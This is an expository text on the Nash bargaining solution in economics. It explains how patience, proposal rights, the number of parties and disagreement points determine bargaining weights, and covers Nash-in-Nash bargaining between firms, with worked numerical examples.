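so each party's weight is proportional to 1/r_i, the inverse of its discount rate. Scaled to sum to 1, the weights are a1 = r2/(r1 + r2) and a2 = r1/(r1 + r2).

The rest of the argument is the same as with equal weights. The peak of the weighted product lies between the two proposals, which converge to it as the rounds get shorter.

With yearly rounds in the example, party 1's proposal of 0.683 and party 2's of 0.650 both give a weighted product of 0.5288, just below the maximum of 0.5291 at 0.667. The length of a round affects the gap between the proposals but not the weights, so a modeller needs only the ratio of the discount rates to choose the weights. Kawamori (2014), in *A noncooperative foundation of the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution*, also obtains inverse discount rates as weights in a game with several parties, where the first to reject a proposal makes the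 next one.

Suppose that party 1's utility from a share x is sqrt(x), with the discount rates still at 5% and 10%. The weighted Nash solution maximises (sqrt(x))^(2/3) (1 - x)^(1/3), which equals x^(1/3) (1 - x)^(1/3). The exponents are equal, so the parties split the money equally, even though party 1's discount rate is half of party 2's.

This is because a discount rate applies to utility, and party 1's utility now changes more slowly than the money it receives. Party 1 values $100 in a year at sqrt(100) exp(-0.05), or 9.51, the same as $90.48 today. Party 2, whose utility equals the money it receives, would also accept $90.48 today instead of $100 in a year. The two parties make the same choices between sums and dates, so the game treats them alike.

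### Turning patience into utility

One can remove a difference in discount rates from any version of the game with lump-sum payoffs by changing the utilities. Suppose party i values an agreement reached at time t at u_i exp(-r_i t), where u_i is its utility if the agreement comes at once. Choose any positive rate r and raise this value to the power r/r_i. The result is

u_i^(r/r_i) exp(-r t).

A larger number stays larger after this change, so party i still makes the same choices. But both parties now discount at the rate r. As the 1989 survey points out, the same preferences over sums and dates are consistent with any discount factor between 0 and 1 if the utilities change to match.

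The symmetric Nash product of the new utilities is u1^(r/r1) u2^(r/r2). Its exponents are in the ratio 1/r1 to 1/r2, like the weights derived from the game, so the same agreement maximises this product and the weighted product from the game. The choice of r does not affect the agreement, because doubling r, for example, only squares the product. The firms in the example can therefore be described in any of the following ways.

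| Party 1's utility and discount rate | Party 2's utility and discount rate | Product to maximise | Party 1's share of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, 5% | 1 - x, 10% | x^(2/3) (1 - x)^(1/3) | $66.67 |
| x, 5% | sqrt(1 - x), 5% | x sqrt(1 - x) | $66.67 |
| x^2, 10% | 1 - x, 10% | x^2 (1 - x) | $66.67 |

Using x^2 as party 1's utility makes the frontier bend inwards, so the set of utility pairs is no longer convex. Nash's theory in its usual form requires a convex set, but the limit result still holds. According to the survey, the game has a unique equilibrium if the logarithms of the utilities are concave, and raising a utility to a power multiplies its logarithm by a positive constant, which keeps it concave. If the original utilities are concave, a modeller can keep the set convex by choosing a common rate no higher than the lower of the two original rates, because the new utilities will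 then be concave too.

This freedom disappears when the utilities also describe attitudes to gambles, as in the breakdown version of the game. Payments over time create a similar restriction. In *The Time-Preference Nash Solution* by Dagan, Volij and Winter (2001), an agreement can provide one outcome until some date and another afterwards, and a party's utility is the discounted total over time. Two utility functions then describe the same preferences only if they differ in nothing but their zero and unit. Taking the square root of the total would preserve the ranking of such agreements, but the result would no longer be a discounted total of what the party enjoys at each moment. For a party that values a stream of wages or profits this way, the discount rate is therefore part of its preferences rather than a choice about how to describe them.

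### Two meanings of equal bargaining power

Economists describe the result for unequal patience in two ways, since the same division can be treated as a weighted or a symmetric Nash solution. The first way makes equal bargaining power a condition for the game to give the Nash solution. The parties have equal power if they discount at the same rate. Otherwise, the more patient party has more power and a larger weight. Anbarci and Sun summarise the 1986 article on economic modelling this way, with the parties' relative discount factors determining the weights.

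The abstract of that article, by Binmore and colleagues, does not include that condition. It describes the limit as the Nash solution "with utilities that reflect the incentive to settle" and the proper disagreement point. On this account, the utilities account for unequal patience, and the solution remains symmetric.

The 1989 survey, which shares two authors with the 1986 article, uses both descriptions. Binmore and colleagues call the limit an asymmetric Nash solution for convenience, but warn that "such an interpretation should not be pushed beyond its limitations", since the same outcome is a symmetric Nash solution under other utilities.

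The main argument for putting patience into the utilities is that a discount rate alone does not measure it. The party with square-root utility and a rate of 5% was no more willing to wait for money than the party with a rate of 10%, so it would be odd to say that the first party had twice the bargaining power. Dagan and colleagues define the solution by what the parties would choose, which does not depend on how anyone writes down their utilities. They call an agreement a Nash agreement if, whenever one party would rather wait some length of time for another outcome than accept the agreement now, the other party would rather wait just as long for the agreement than accept that outcome now.

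Dagan and colleagues assume a common discount factor, but the test refers only to outcomes and dates, so we can apply it to the two firms. An equal split fails the test. Party 1 would wait up to 3.6 years to get $60 instead of $50, while party 2 would wait only 2.2 years to keep its $50 instead of falling to $40. With a delay of three years, party 1 would hold out and party 2 would give in. A split that gives party 1 two-thirds passes. Party 1 would wait up to 2.4 years to get $75 instead of $66.67, but party 2 would wait up to 2.9 years to keep its $33.33 instead of falling to $25. Likewise, party 2 would wait up to 1.8 years to get $40, but party 1 would wait up to 2.1 years to avoid falling to $60. For any other change, too, the party asking for more would give up before the party resisting it.

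One of the axioms in the same paper requires the solution to move in a party's favour if that party becomes more patient and the other less patient. The discount factor is fixed in the paper's model, so a change in patience must be represented in the utility functions.

The case for weights is mostly practical. An economist usually has utilities already, such as money profits or the utilities that describe workers' attitudes to risk elsewhere in a model, and replacing them for the bargaining stage would be awkward. If those utilities are held constant, a change in party 2's borrowing rate changes only the weights, not the frontier. If the parties care about streams of payments, one may also be able to measure their discount rates separately from their utilities, which would give the weights a clear meaning.

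If every outcome is described as symmetric, the word also carries little information. Any division of a sum of 1 that gives party 1 a share s is the symmetric solution for the utilities x^s and (1 - x)^(1-s). Knowing that a model uses the symmetric solution therefore doesn't help a reader work out how the money is divided unless the reader also knows the model's utilities.

Negotiating skill plays no part in either account. The 1989 survey keeps Nash's assumption that the parties are equally skilled at bargaining but allows one to be more patient. Party 1 gets $66.67 because it loses less by waiting, and a more skilled negotiator in party 2's position could not get more.

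### Choosing or estimating a weight

Published models often include a weight with no explanation of what it stands for. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) generalises a solution that adds rescaled utilities instead of multiplying gains, and describes its weights as representing each individual's bargaining power. *Applying the Nash Bargaining Solution for a Reasonable Royalty II* (2024) describes the original Nash solution as having a fixed weight of 1/2, which represents equal bargaining power. These descriptions are common, but they don't help anyone decide whether the weight in a particular market should be 0.5 or 0.7.

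*Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) calls the weighted solution "meaningless without a concrete weight-attributing mechanism", because arbitrary weights can produce any point on the frontier. Its own mechanism, drawn from the psychology of perception, assigns each party a constant k_i and gives party 1 the weight k2/(k1 + k2). This is the same formula as in the alternating-offer game, with k_i in place of the discount rate. A weight of 2/3 alone is not evidence that one party is more patient, because other mechanisms can produce it.

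In the alternating-offer game where impatience is the only reason to settle early, the ratio of the weights, a1/a2, equals party 2's discount rate divided by party 1's. Patience can plausibly explain a given pair of weights only if the parties' discount rates could plausibly differ by that ratio.

| Weight of party 1 | Party 2's discount rate as a multiple of party 1's | Party 2's rate if party 1's is 5% a year |
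|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 11.7% |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 45% |

A weight of 0.6 could reflect an ordinary difference in borrowing costs between a large firm and a small one. A weight of 0.9 would make sense only if party 2 paid something like credit-card interest. A modeller who uses that weight probably has another advantage in mind and should say which.

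If the utilities are money, a default weight of 0.5 assumes that both parties discount money at the same rate. This is reasonable when both can borrow and lend freely at one market rate, because each then values future payments at that rate, however impatient its managers are. It is less reasonable when one side is short of cash. In the example of the two firms, party 1 would get $50 under the default instead of $66.67. If the modeller has rewritten the utilities with a common discount rate, equal weights are correct because the utilities in the Nash product already include the difference in patience.

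Combining the two methods counts patience twice. Suppose a modeller writes party 2's utility as sqrt(1 - x) so that both parties discount at 5%, and then adds weights of 2/3 and 1/3 because party 1 is more patient. The product is x^(2/3) (1 - x)^(1/6), and party 1 gets $80.

The same mistake is harder to notice when the discount rate comes from a survey or an experiment. If party 1 is indifferent between $90.48 today and $100 in a year, it discounts money at 10%. That rate applies when utility equals money. If the modeller instead gives party 1 the utility sqrt(x), the matching rate is 5%, because taking the square root halves the rate. Using 10% with the square root gives the parties equal weights, since party 2's rate is also 10%, and the solution then gives party 1 only $33.33. The correct answer is $50, because the two parties make the same choices between sums of money at different dates.

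The royalty paper contains a similar overlap, but with disagreement payoffs instead of patience. In one of its cases, each party's perceived bargaining strength equals its disagreement payoff, which makes party 1's weight 1/2 + (d1 - d2)/2. Suppose the total is 1, with d1 = 0.3 and d2 = 0.1. The symmetric solution gives party 1 0.60, which is its own 0.3 plus half of the remaining 0.6. In the paper's case, party 1's weight is 0.6, so it gets 0.66. Its higher disagreement payoff raises both its starting point and its share of the gain. Negotiators may well think of their position that way, but in the alternating-offer game with impatience, the weights depend only on the discount rates.

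An economist who estimates a weight from data still has to assume a utility function for each party. Suppose party 1 gets two thirds of the money in many observed deals. If each party's utility equals the money it receives, the estimated weight on party 1 is 2/3. If party 2's utility is instead the square root of its money, the same deals imply a weight of 1/2. Both assumptions fit the observed shares equally well, so the estimated weight is meaningful only together with the assumed utilities.

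A policy can also change a weight that an economist has estimated. If a loan programme cut party 2's borrowing rate from 10% to 5%, the game would predict a fall in party 1's share from $66.67 to $50, while a model that kept the estimated weight of 2/3 would predict no change. Keeping the weight constant would be right if it came from some other advantage that the programme did not affect. The economist therefore has to identify the source of the weight before predicting the policy's effect.

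Anbarci and Sun note that early search models, such as Peter Diamond's in 1982, used the symmetric solution, while many later ones allow unequal weights and rely on the alternating-offer game to justify them. For simplicity, these models give everyone the same discount rate. The game would then imply equal weights, so differences in patience cannot justify unequal ones. Giving firms and workers different rates would remove the contradiction, but Anbarci and Sun expect that it would make the models very complicated, if not intractable.

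They propose a different game for such models, one that ends after a single exchange and needs no discounting. Party 1 proposes a division. Party 2 answers with a counterproposal and a probability p that the talks continue. If the talks break down, both get nothing. If they continue, party 1 chooses between the counterproposal and its own original proposal, with the payoffs from the original multiplied by q = p^((1-a)/a). The equilibrium is the weighted Nash solution in which party 1's weight is a. With a = 1/2, q equals p, so party 2 must accept a 10% risk of failure to cut the value of party 1's original proposal by 10%. With a = 2/3, q is the square root of p, and the same cut requires a 19% risk. Party 1 gets more in the second case because party 2 must take a larger risk to put the same pressure on it.

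This game is consistent with a common discount rate, but the exponent in its rules is the weight in another form. A modeller would still need some feature of the actual negotiation to justify an exponent of one half instead of one. A difference in how often each side makes offers is easier to observe, and it can produce unequal weights even when both sides are equally patient.

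## Setting the weights when proposal rights differ or more than two parties bargain

Under strict alternation, both parties propose equally often. In other negotiations one side makes most of the offers, as when a large firm sends contract drafts and a small supplier mostly accepts or rejects them. In the simplest models, a party's bargaining weight equals its share of the proposals. The same rule can hold for three or more parties, but only under stronger assumptions. Industries in which many pairs of firms negotiate at once need a different model.

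### Drawing the proposer at random

Suppose that a random draw in each round makes party 1 the proposer with probability p and party 2 the proposer with probability 1 - p, regardless of who proposed last. The parties divide a sum of 1, value money in proportion to the amount and have the same discount factor, delta. Let V be party 1's expected share before the draw. The parties agree at once, so party 2's expected share is 1 - V.

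A responder accepts the discounted value of what it expects from the next draw, which is delta V for party 1 and delta (1 - V) for party 2. These amounts add up to delta. Whoever proposes keeps its own value of waiting plus the 1 - delta saved by agreeing now. Party 1 therefore gets delta V in any case, and the saving with probability p:

V = delta V + p(1 - delta)

This gives V = p, so party 1's expected share equals its chance of proposing, whatever the discount factor. The result holds without taking the limit, so a fair draw gives the parties equal expected shares even if the rounds are long. As under alternation, the equilibrium is unique.

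The division still depends on who is drawn to propose. With p = 1/2 and delta = 0.9, party 1 gets 0.55 if it proposes and 0.45 if it doesn't, compared with 0.526 and 0.474 under alternation. Proposing is worth more under the random draw because the responder can't be sure of proposing next. The gap between party 1's two shares under the random draw is 1 - delta, so it disappears as rounds get shorter. Party 1 then gets p whoever proposes, which is its share in the weighted Nash solution with weights p and 1 - p.

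When the frontier is curved, the outcome matches the Nash solution exactly only in the limit as delta approaches 1. For example, assume party 1's utility is the square root of its share of the money, party 2's utility equals its share, and delta is 0.9. If each party is equally likely to propose in each round, party 1 gets 0.402 of the money when it proposes first and 0.269 when party 2 does, an average of 0.336. The Nash solution gives it 0.333.

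If the discount factors also differ, the same steps give party 1 an expected share of

p(1 - delta_2) / [p(1 - delta_2) + (1 - p)(1 - delta_1)].

As rounds get shorter, each party's weight becomes proportional to its chance of proposing divided by its discount rate. In the example with discount rates of 5% and 10%, the more patient firm gets two thirds of the money if both firms are equally likely to propose. If the less patient firm proposes twice as often as the other, they split the money equally.

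A party that makes every offer gets the whole sum. Binmore and colleagues leave models with only one proposer out of their survey because these fit awkwardly with the usual meaning of bargaining.

### Letting the next proposer depend on the last one

Real proposal rights may follow a pattern between strict alternation and independent draws. For instance, the party that made the last offer might often make the next one too. *Non-cooperative Support for the Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solution* (Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski, 2010) covers all these cases with one theorem, for any number of parties.

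In their game, every party must accept a proposal for it to take effect. After a refusal, there is a small chance that the talks break down and everyone gets zero. Otherwise a Markov process picks the next proposer, so each party's chance of proposing next depends only on who proposed last. The process must be irreducible, so that every party eventually gets a turn whoever starts. Each party then has a definite long-run share of the proposals. As the chance of breakdown goes to zero, every stationary equilibrium approaches the Nash solution weighted by these shares.

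For example, suppose there are two parties. After making a proposal, party 1 also makes the next one with probability 0.8, while party 2 does the same after its own proposals with probability 0.6. In the long run, the turn must pass from party 1 to party 2 as often as it passes back. If party 1's long-run share of the proposals is m, then 0.2m = 0.4(1 - m), so m = 2/3.

Let x be party 1's share of the sum under its own proposal and y its share under party 2's, and let delta now be the probability that the talks survive a refusal. The indifference equations are

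1 - x = delta [0.8(1 - x) + 0.2(1 - y)]

y = delta [0.4x + 0.6y]

and their solution is x = (1 - 0.6 delta)/(1 - 0.4 delta) and y = 0.4 delta/(1 - 0.4 delta). The table compares this process with one in which the turn passes a tenth as often, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04 instead of 0.2 and 0.4. Party 1's long-run share of the proposals is 2/3 in both.

| Chance that talks survive a refusal | Turn passes often: party 1's share if it proposes / if party 2 does | Turn passes rarely: party 1's share if it proposes / if party 2 does |
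|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.719 / 0.563 | 0.883 / 0.234 |
| 0.99 | 0.672 / 0.656 | 0.715 / 0.571 |
| 0.999 | 0.667 / 0.666 | 0.672 / 0.656 |
| Limit | 0.667 / 0.667 | 0.667 / 0.667 |

Britz and colleagues point out that in the limit only each party's long-run share of proposals matters, not the transition probabilities that produce it. Away from the limit, those probabilities matter a good deal. The weighted Nash solution is a good approximation only if a refusal is much less likely to end the talks than to pass the turn. If one side tends to keep the right to propose for a long time, a modeller should ask who has it now. In both processes, party 1 still gets exactly 2/3 on average if the first proposer is drawn with the long-run probabilities.

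The weights also follow from the indifference equations. When the turn passes often and delta is 0.9, party 1 gets 28% more under its own proposal than under party 2's, and party 2 gets 56% more under its own than under party 1's. The ratio of these percentages is always 1 to 2, even with a curved frontier, because each party's acceptance depends on how soon it is likely to propose. The weights are in the inverse ratio, as with unequal discount rates, so party 1's weight is twice party 2's.

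In familiar special cases, a fixed order of proposers gives all parties equal weights, and drawing each proposer independently with constant probabilities gives each party a weight equal to its probability of proposing. But the theorem covers only stationary equilibria, and with three or more parties there can be many non-stationary ones.

### Three parties and any division at all

The 1989 survey describes an example by Avner Shaked in which three parties take turns proposing how to divide a sum of 1. The other two reply in order, starting with the next proposer, and both must accept. If either refuses, the next party makes a proposal one round later. When delta is at least 1/2, every possible division is agreed immediately in some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

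A division that gives party 1 nothing and the others half each can be an equilibrium, even though party 1 has to propose it. Suppose party 1 instead asks for 0.2 and offers the others 0.4 each. In the equilibrium, everyone then expects party 2 to get the whole sum in the next round. That is worth at least 0.5 to party 2 now, so it refuses the 0.4, and party 1 gains nothing. If party 1 asks for any positive amount, the other two share less than 1, so at least one of them must get less than half. That party refuses if everyone expects it to get the whole sum in the next round. The parties punish any later departure from the new plan in the same way.

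This can't happen with two parties. Even if the responder expects the whole sum next round, that is worth only delta now, so the proposer can offer delta and keep the rest. With two responders, each might expect the whole sum next round, so the proposer could have to offer them 2 delta in total, which leaves it nothing once delta reaches 1/2. Shorter rounds don't help, because they raise delta. At a discount rate of 5% a year, delta is above 1/2 for any round shorter than about 14 years.

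Stationary strategies rule out these punishments, because the parties cannot change their expectations after a greedy demand. If each party gets s when it proposes, the next in line accepts delta s, and the third accepts delta^2 s because it would have to wait two rounds for its turn. The shares are in the ratio 1 : delta : delta^2. With delta = 0.9, they are 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299. As delta approaches 1, each party's share approaches a third, as in the symmetric Nash solution.

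With more than two parties, the prediction depends on assuming stationarity, which can be derived in the two-party game. According to the survey, Binmore got the same division in 1986 by assuming that the parties' expectations about the future change continuously. Kultti and Vartiainen (2009), in *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space*, cite a result of Chatterjee and Sabourian that parties who dislike complicated strategies would choose stationary ones anyway. These defences are reasonable for a model of ordinary negotiators, but each adds an assumption, about expectations or a preference for simple strategies, that Rubinstein's two-party result doesn't need.

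Other economists have changed the rules of the game instead. According to Britz and colleagues, Krishna and Serrano let parties leave with their share after a partial agreement, and Chae and Yang had the proposer negotiate with one responder at a time. Both games have a single equilibrium that approaches the Nash solution. They suit negotiations that can proceed piece by piece, but not those where nobody gets anything until everyone signs.

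### Why the frontier must be smooth

With three parties, even stationary equilibria can fail to approach the Nash solution. Kultti and Vartiainen study a game with a fixed order of proposers and a common discount factor. They show that all stationary equilibria approach the symmetric Nash solution as rounds get shorter if the frontier is smooth, meaning it has no corners or edges. Britz and colleagues' theorem also requires a smooth frontier.

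Kultti and Vartiainen give an example of what can go wrong. Parties 1 and 2 share a sum of 1, while party 3 can get a payoff of 1 without reducing the others' payoffs. The Nash solution gives parties 1 and 2 half each. In the game, the parties propose in the order 1, 2, 3, and all three must accept a proposal for it to pass.

If party 2 refuses party 1's offer, it proposes in the next round. If party 1 refuses party 2's offer, it must first sit through party 3's turn. Let A be party 1's share when it proposes and B party 2's share when it proposes. Then

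1 - A = delta B and 1 - B = delta^2 A,

so A = (1 - delta)/(1 - delta^3) and B = (1 - delta^2)/(1 - delta^3). In the limit, party 1 gets 1/3 and party 2 gets 2/3. Party 1 is in the same position as a party with twice the discount rate, because it waits two rounds where party 2 waits one.

In this example party 3 doesn't care how the others divide their sum, which allows additional stationary equilibria. Kultti and Vartiainen avoid this by tilting the frontier slightly so that party 3's payoff trades off against the others'. The stationary equilibrium is then unique, and its limit is still close to 1/3 and 2/3.

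On a smooth frontier, by contrast, a small part of one party's payoff can go to the others in any proportion, so every party bargains against every other on equal terms. In the example, however, party 3 has almost nothing to trade with party 1 or party 2, and its turn only delays party 1's reply. Corners don't cause this problem with two parties, since each has only one opponent.

Rounding off the edge by a tiny amount barely changes the Nash solution but moves the limit of the game from near (1/3, 2/3) to near (1/2, 1/2). Kultti and Vartiainen suggest that the fault lies with the game, whose outcome can depend on very fine details. They also consider the opposite reading, that Nash's independence axiom is too insensitive to what changes when one party's payoff no longer depends on the others'. Applied models need care when some parties must sign an agreement but have little stake in its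 terms, because those parties' turns to propose can still shift money between the others.

### Bargaining over a single number

Sometimes three or more parties must agree on one number, such as a tax rate or the location of a school along a road, and can't compensate each other, so the number fixes everyone's payoff. For this setting, *One-dimensional bargaining with Markov recognition probabilities* (Herings and Predtetchinski, 2010) finds no general relationship between the limit of the game and the Nash solution. The limit need not be the median party's favourite number either.

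For example, let three parties with equal chances of proposing have favourite points 0, 0.8 and 1, and let each party's utility be 1 minus its distance from the agreed point. The parties at 0.8 and 1 both want to move the agreement up from anywhere below 0.8, so two thirds of the proposals push upwards. If the expected agreement is E, the party at 1 accepts nothing below delta E, and the party at 0 accepts nothing more than 1 - delta above that. Upward proposals go to the top of this range and downward ones to the bottom, which gives

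E = delta E + (2/3)(1 - delta),

so E = 2/3. The symmetric Nash solution is 0.638, and the median party's favourite is 0.8.

The middle party affects the game only by proposing on the same side as the party at 1. The equation for E omits its utility, which does appear in the Nash product. Britz and colleagues conclude that their result needs a full range of trade-offs between the parties, so their theorem doesn't justify applying a three-party Nash product to a tax rate or a policy position.

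### Many pairs of firms at once

In many industries, a few large sellers negotiate separately with a few large buyers. Lee, Whinston and Yurukoglu (2021), in *Structural empirical analysis of contracting in vertical markets*, cite consumer-goods makers and supermarkets, hospitals and health insurers, and Disney and cable companies. The deals affect each other. If Walmart gets a lower wholesale price from Procter & Gamble, its rival Target loses customers, which changes what Target would accept.

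Competition law usually stops rivals from contracting with each other, so a single Nash product for all the firms would not fit. Economists instead use a solution that Henrick Horn and Asher Wolinsky proposed in 1988. Each pair agrees on the Nash solution to its own bargaining problem, assuming that all the other pairs agree on their expected terms. Economists call this "Nash-in-Nash" because it is a Nash equilibrium between pairs that each use the Nash bargaining solution.

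Suppose an insurer earns $100 million before paying hospitals if it has contracts with both hospitals in a city, $80 million with only one and nothing with neither. The hospitals have no costs. Given the insurer's contract with hospital 2, a contract with hospital 1 adds $20 million to its earnings. With equal weights, hospital 1 gets half of that, or $10 million. Hospital 2 gets the same, and the insurer keeps $80 million.

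If the hospitals merge and negotiate together, the insurer loses both when talks fail. The merged hospital adds $100 million and gets $50 million, up from a total of $20 million. *Revisiting the Impact of Upstream Mergers with Downstream Complements and Substitutes* (2024) notes that the US Federal Trade Commission makes this assumption about failed talks when it evaluates hospital mergers. The paper also shows that the effect reverses for complements. If the insurer earned only $30 million with one hospital, each would add $70 million and get $35 million. A merger would then reduce their total from $70 million to $50 million.

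### An alternating-offer game for many pairs

Critics called Nash-in-Nash ad hoc. Its defenders usually assumed that each firm sends a separate agent to each negotiation and that its agents can't talk to each other until they finish. But an insurer that has just failed to agree with one hospital would surely tell the people negotiating with the other. *"Nash-in-Nash" Bargaining* (Collard-Wexler, Gowrisankaran and Lee, 2019) extends the alternating-offer game to many buyers and sellers without separating a firm's agents in this way.

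In odd rounds, every buyer makes private offers to all the sellers with which it has no agreement yet. In even rounds, the sellers make the offers. A firm can accept some offers and refuse others, and it can coordinate its choices across negotiations. Each agreement fixes a lump-sum payment. At the end of each round, everyone learns what the others offered and accepted. A firm that receives an unexpected offer assumes that the offers it can't see are as expected.

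As rounds get shorter, prices can approach the Nash-in-Nash prices, with weights for each pair that depend on patience as in the two-party game. This requires every pair to gain from its agreement when all the others agree. It also helps if partners are substitutes, so that losing several at once costs a firm at least as much as the sum of the separate losses. The insurer with the $80 million figure meets this condition, because losing both hospitals costs it $100 million, while the separate losses total $40 million. If all firms meet it, there is an equilibrium in which every pair immediately agrees on the price it would reach in a two-party game with the other agreements in place.

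Agreements can be complementary to some extent, as long as no firm would prefer to drop any of its agreements at the Nash-in-Nash prices. Collard-Wexler and colleagues give the example of a car maker that needs parts from three suppliers to make a car worth 1. If any one supplier is missing, the car maker earns nothing, so each supplier adds 1 and would get 0.5. The car maker would then pay 1.5 for the parts and would do better to sign nothing. The insurer with the $30 million figure meets the condition because it pays $70 million and earns $100 million.

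Under these conditions, the Nash-in-Nash outcome is possible. If all remaining pairs always agree immediately and rounds are short, prices must be close to the Nash-in-Nash prices. Ruling out delay takes stronger assumptions. For example, suppose there are two pairs, and each firm would gain 1 from its own pair's deal but lose 10 from the other pair's deal. There is an equilibrium in which neither pair ever agrees, because if one pair signed, the other would sign in the next round.

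Models of one buyer facing several substitutable sellers often meet all the conditions. Collard-Wexler and colleagues find that the 2003 model of hospitals and insurers by Capps, Dranove and Satterthwaite meets them. Conditions on profits are harder to check when each side has several large firms.

The restriction to lump-sum payments excludes much applied work. When two firms can use a lump sum, they choose the other terms to maximise their joint profit, and the bargaining weight affects only how they split it. If they can set only a wholesale price per unit, the weight also affects what consumers pay. Suppose a retailer sells 100 - p units at a price of $p and neither firm has other costs. If the manufacturer has all the weight, it charges $50 wholesale and consumers pay $75. With equal weights, the wholesale price is $25 and consumers pay $62.50. The retailer then earns $1,406 and the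 manufacturer $938, so equal weights give unequal profits. If the retailer has all the weight, consumers pay $50, which is also the price that maximises joint profit.

Economists still use Nash-in-Nash for such contracts. Foros, Kind and Shaffer (2025) use it to ask why suppliers and retailers sometimes prefer simple per-unit prices to more sophisticated contracts. Collard-Wexler and colleagues think the version with separate agents may support the solution in these settings, but their theorem doesn't cover these settings.

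### What happens to the other contracts after a breakdown

Much recent criticism concerns the assumption that a breakdown in one negotiation leaves the other contracts unchanged. Yu and Waehrer (2024), in *Recursive Nash-in-Nash bargaining solution*, object that the standard solution ignores renegotiation and contracts whose terms depend on other agreements, and that its predictions can therefore be counterintuitive. In the car example, suppose the car maker pays its suppliers only if all three sign. If one refuses, the car maker then avoids paying the other two as well. Each supplier gets 1/4 instead of 1/2, and the car maker can afford to produce.

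Renegotiation also changes the insurer example. If talks with hospital 1 failed, hospital 2 would be the insurer's only partner and could ask for half of the $80 million. The insurer would keep $40 million, instead of the $70 million it would keep if hospital 2's price stayed at $10 million. With this lower disagreement payoff, each hospital gets $20 million. This is also its Shapley value, the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the three parties could join. Stole and Zwiebel obtained Shapley values in 1996 from a wage-bargaining game in which all the other negotiations restart after a breakdown.

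A merger would still raise the hospitals' total to $50 million, but from $40 million instead of $20 million, so the predicted increase falls from $30 million to $10 million. Froeb, Mares and Tschantz (2019) make the same criticism more generally in *Modeling Bargaining Competition*, arguing that firms under Nash-in-Nash behave as if they were bargaining against themselves. This makes markets look more competitive before a merger, and the merger more harmful, than in their alternative based on the Shapley value. An antitrust authority therefore needs to know whether existing contracts would stay in force if one negotiation failed. Nash-in-Nash fits better when contracts are long and have staggered end dates, and the alternative fits better when the parties can reopen contracts at any time.

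Froeb and colleagues also object that the outcome depends on who collects the profit. Suppose patients paid the hospitals directly, with $50 million going to each hospital if both were in the network and $80 million to one if it were alone, so that the totals were the same as before. Hospital 1 and the insurer would now split a gain of $50 million, because they ignore the extra $30 million that hospital 2 would collect if they failed to agree. Each hospital pays the insurer $25 million, leaving the insurer with $50 million instead of $80 million.

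Nash-in-Nash also takes the set of trading partners as given, so it leaves out threats to switch to someone new. Suppose a seller and one buyer could share a gain of 10 by trading, the seller and a second buyer could share a gain of 6, and only the first buyer has a contract. With equal weights and no fallback for either side, the price is 5, even though the second buyer would pay up to 6. *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* (2026) ties each party's fallback to stable payoffs, those at which no two parties would both gain by switching to trade with each other. Stable prices in this example run from 6 to 10. One solution that always exists gives each party the average of their highest and lowest stable payoffs, so the price is 8. That solution includes the second buyer's offer in the disagreement point, which is correct only under some assumptions about how the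 talks would end.

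## Choosing the utilities and the disagreement point

Parties that lose nothing by haggling have no reason to settle. Before using a Nash product, a modeler should therefore ask what the parties lose when one of them refuses an offer. A refusal may delay the agreement or put the whole deal at risk. Binmore and colleagues modeled these two motives to settle separately in their 1986 article, and the same two people can reach different agreements depending on which model applies.

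### One house, two prices

In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) uses the example of Aruna, who would sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan, who would pay up to £70,000 for it. A sale would give them a surplus of £20,000 to divide.

Suppose first that delay is the only cost and that both discount money at the same rate. If they never agree, neither gains anything, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). They split the £20,000 equally and the price is £60,000.

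Now suppose that neither minds waiting, but on each day there is a small chance that some outside event ends the talks. Aruna would then sell to somebody else at a profit of £3,000, and Mohan would buy a different house at a profit of £7,000. These breakdown payoffs are now the disagreement point. They leave £10,000 to divide, so Aruna's profit is £8,000, Mohan's is £12,000 and the price is £58,000. If Aruna could expect a profit of £8,000 after a breakdown instead of £3,000, the price would be £60,500. (A rival buyer to whom she could turn whenever she chose would be an outside option, which works differently.)

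All of these profits must be measured from the same starting value, and the example shows how easy it is to get this wrong. Muthoo's outside event is a rise in the housing market, after which Aruna values her house at £80,000 and sells it for £83,000. Her profit is £3,000 over the new value, but £33,000 over the £50,000 from which her profit on a sale to Mohan is measured. If the example is taken literally, she would hope for a breakdown. The £3,000 belongs in the Nash product only if she still values the house at £50,000 after the event.

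Breakdown payoffs can also be negative. In another of Muthoo's examples, a thief is negotiating a bribe with a corrupt policeman, and the talks break down if an honest one turns up. Suppose the thief has stolen $1 million and would then have to return it and pay a $400,000 fine, while the corrupt policeman would get no bribe. With a bribe of B million dollars, the thief gains 1.4 - B million over breakdown and the policeman gains B million, so if neither man is averse to risk, the bribe is $700,000. Without the fine, it would be $500,000.

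### Why a shared risk gives equal weights

In the time model, a party that refuses an offer gives up one sum now for another later, so its utilities must represent how it trades money against time. In the breakdown model, refusing an offer is a gamble between the party's own proposal in the next round and its breakdown payoff, so the model needs von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities.

The weights are equal because a single event ends the talks for both parties. A refusal therefore reduces both parties' expected gains over breakdown by the same fraction, as a common discount factor does in the time model.

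A modeller cannot produce these equal weights by raising the utilities to powers, as one can in the time model, because that would change the parties' choices between gambles. A party whose utility is the square root of its money is indifferent between $25 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing, since half of 10 is 5. Squaring its utility would make it prefer the gamble to any certain amount below $50.

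The weights become unequal again if the risk of breakdown depends on who refuses. *Alternating-Offer Bargaining Games over the Gaussian Interference Channel* (2010), which applies the game to two users whose signals interfere with each other, uses a different breakdown probability for each party's refusals. Suppose the probability is 1% after party 1 refuses and 2% after party 2 refuses, and the parties are dividing $100 with breakdown payoffs of zero. Refusing loses party 2 twice as large a fraction of its gain, on average, as it loses party 1, so the weights are close to 2/3 for party 1 and 1/3 for party 2. As both probabilities shrink in the same proportion, party 1's share tends to $66.67.

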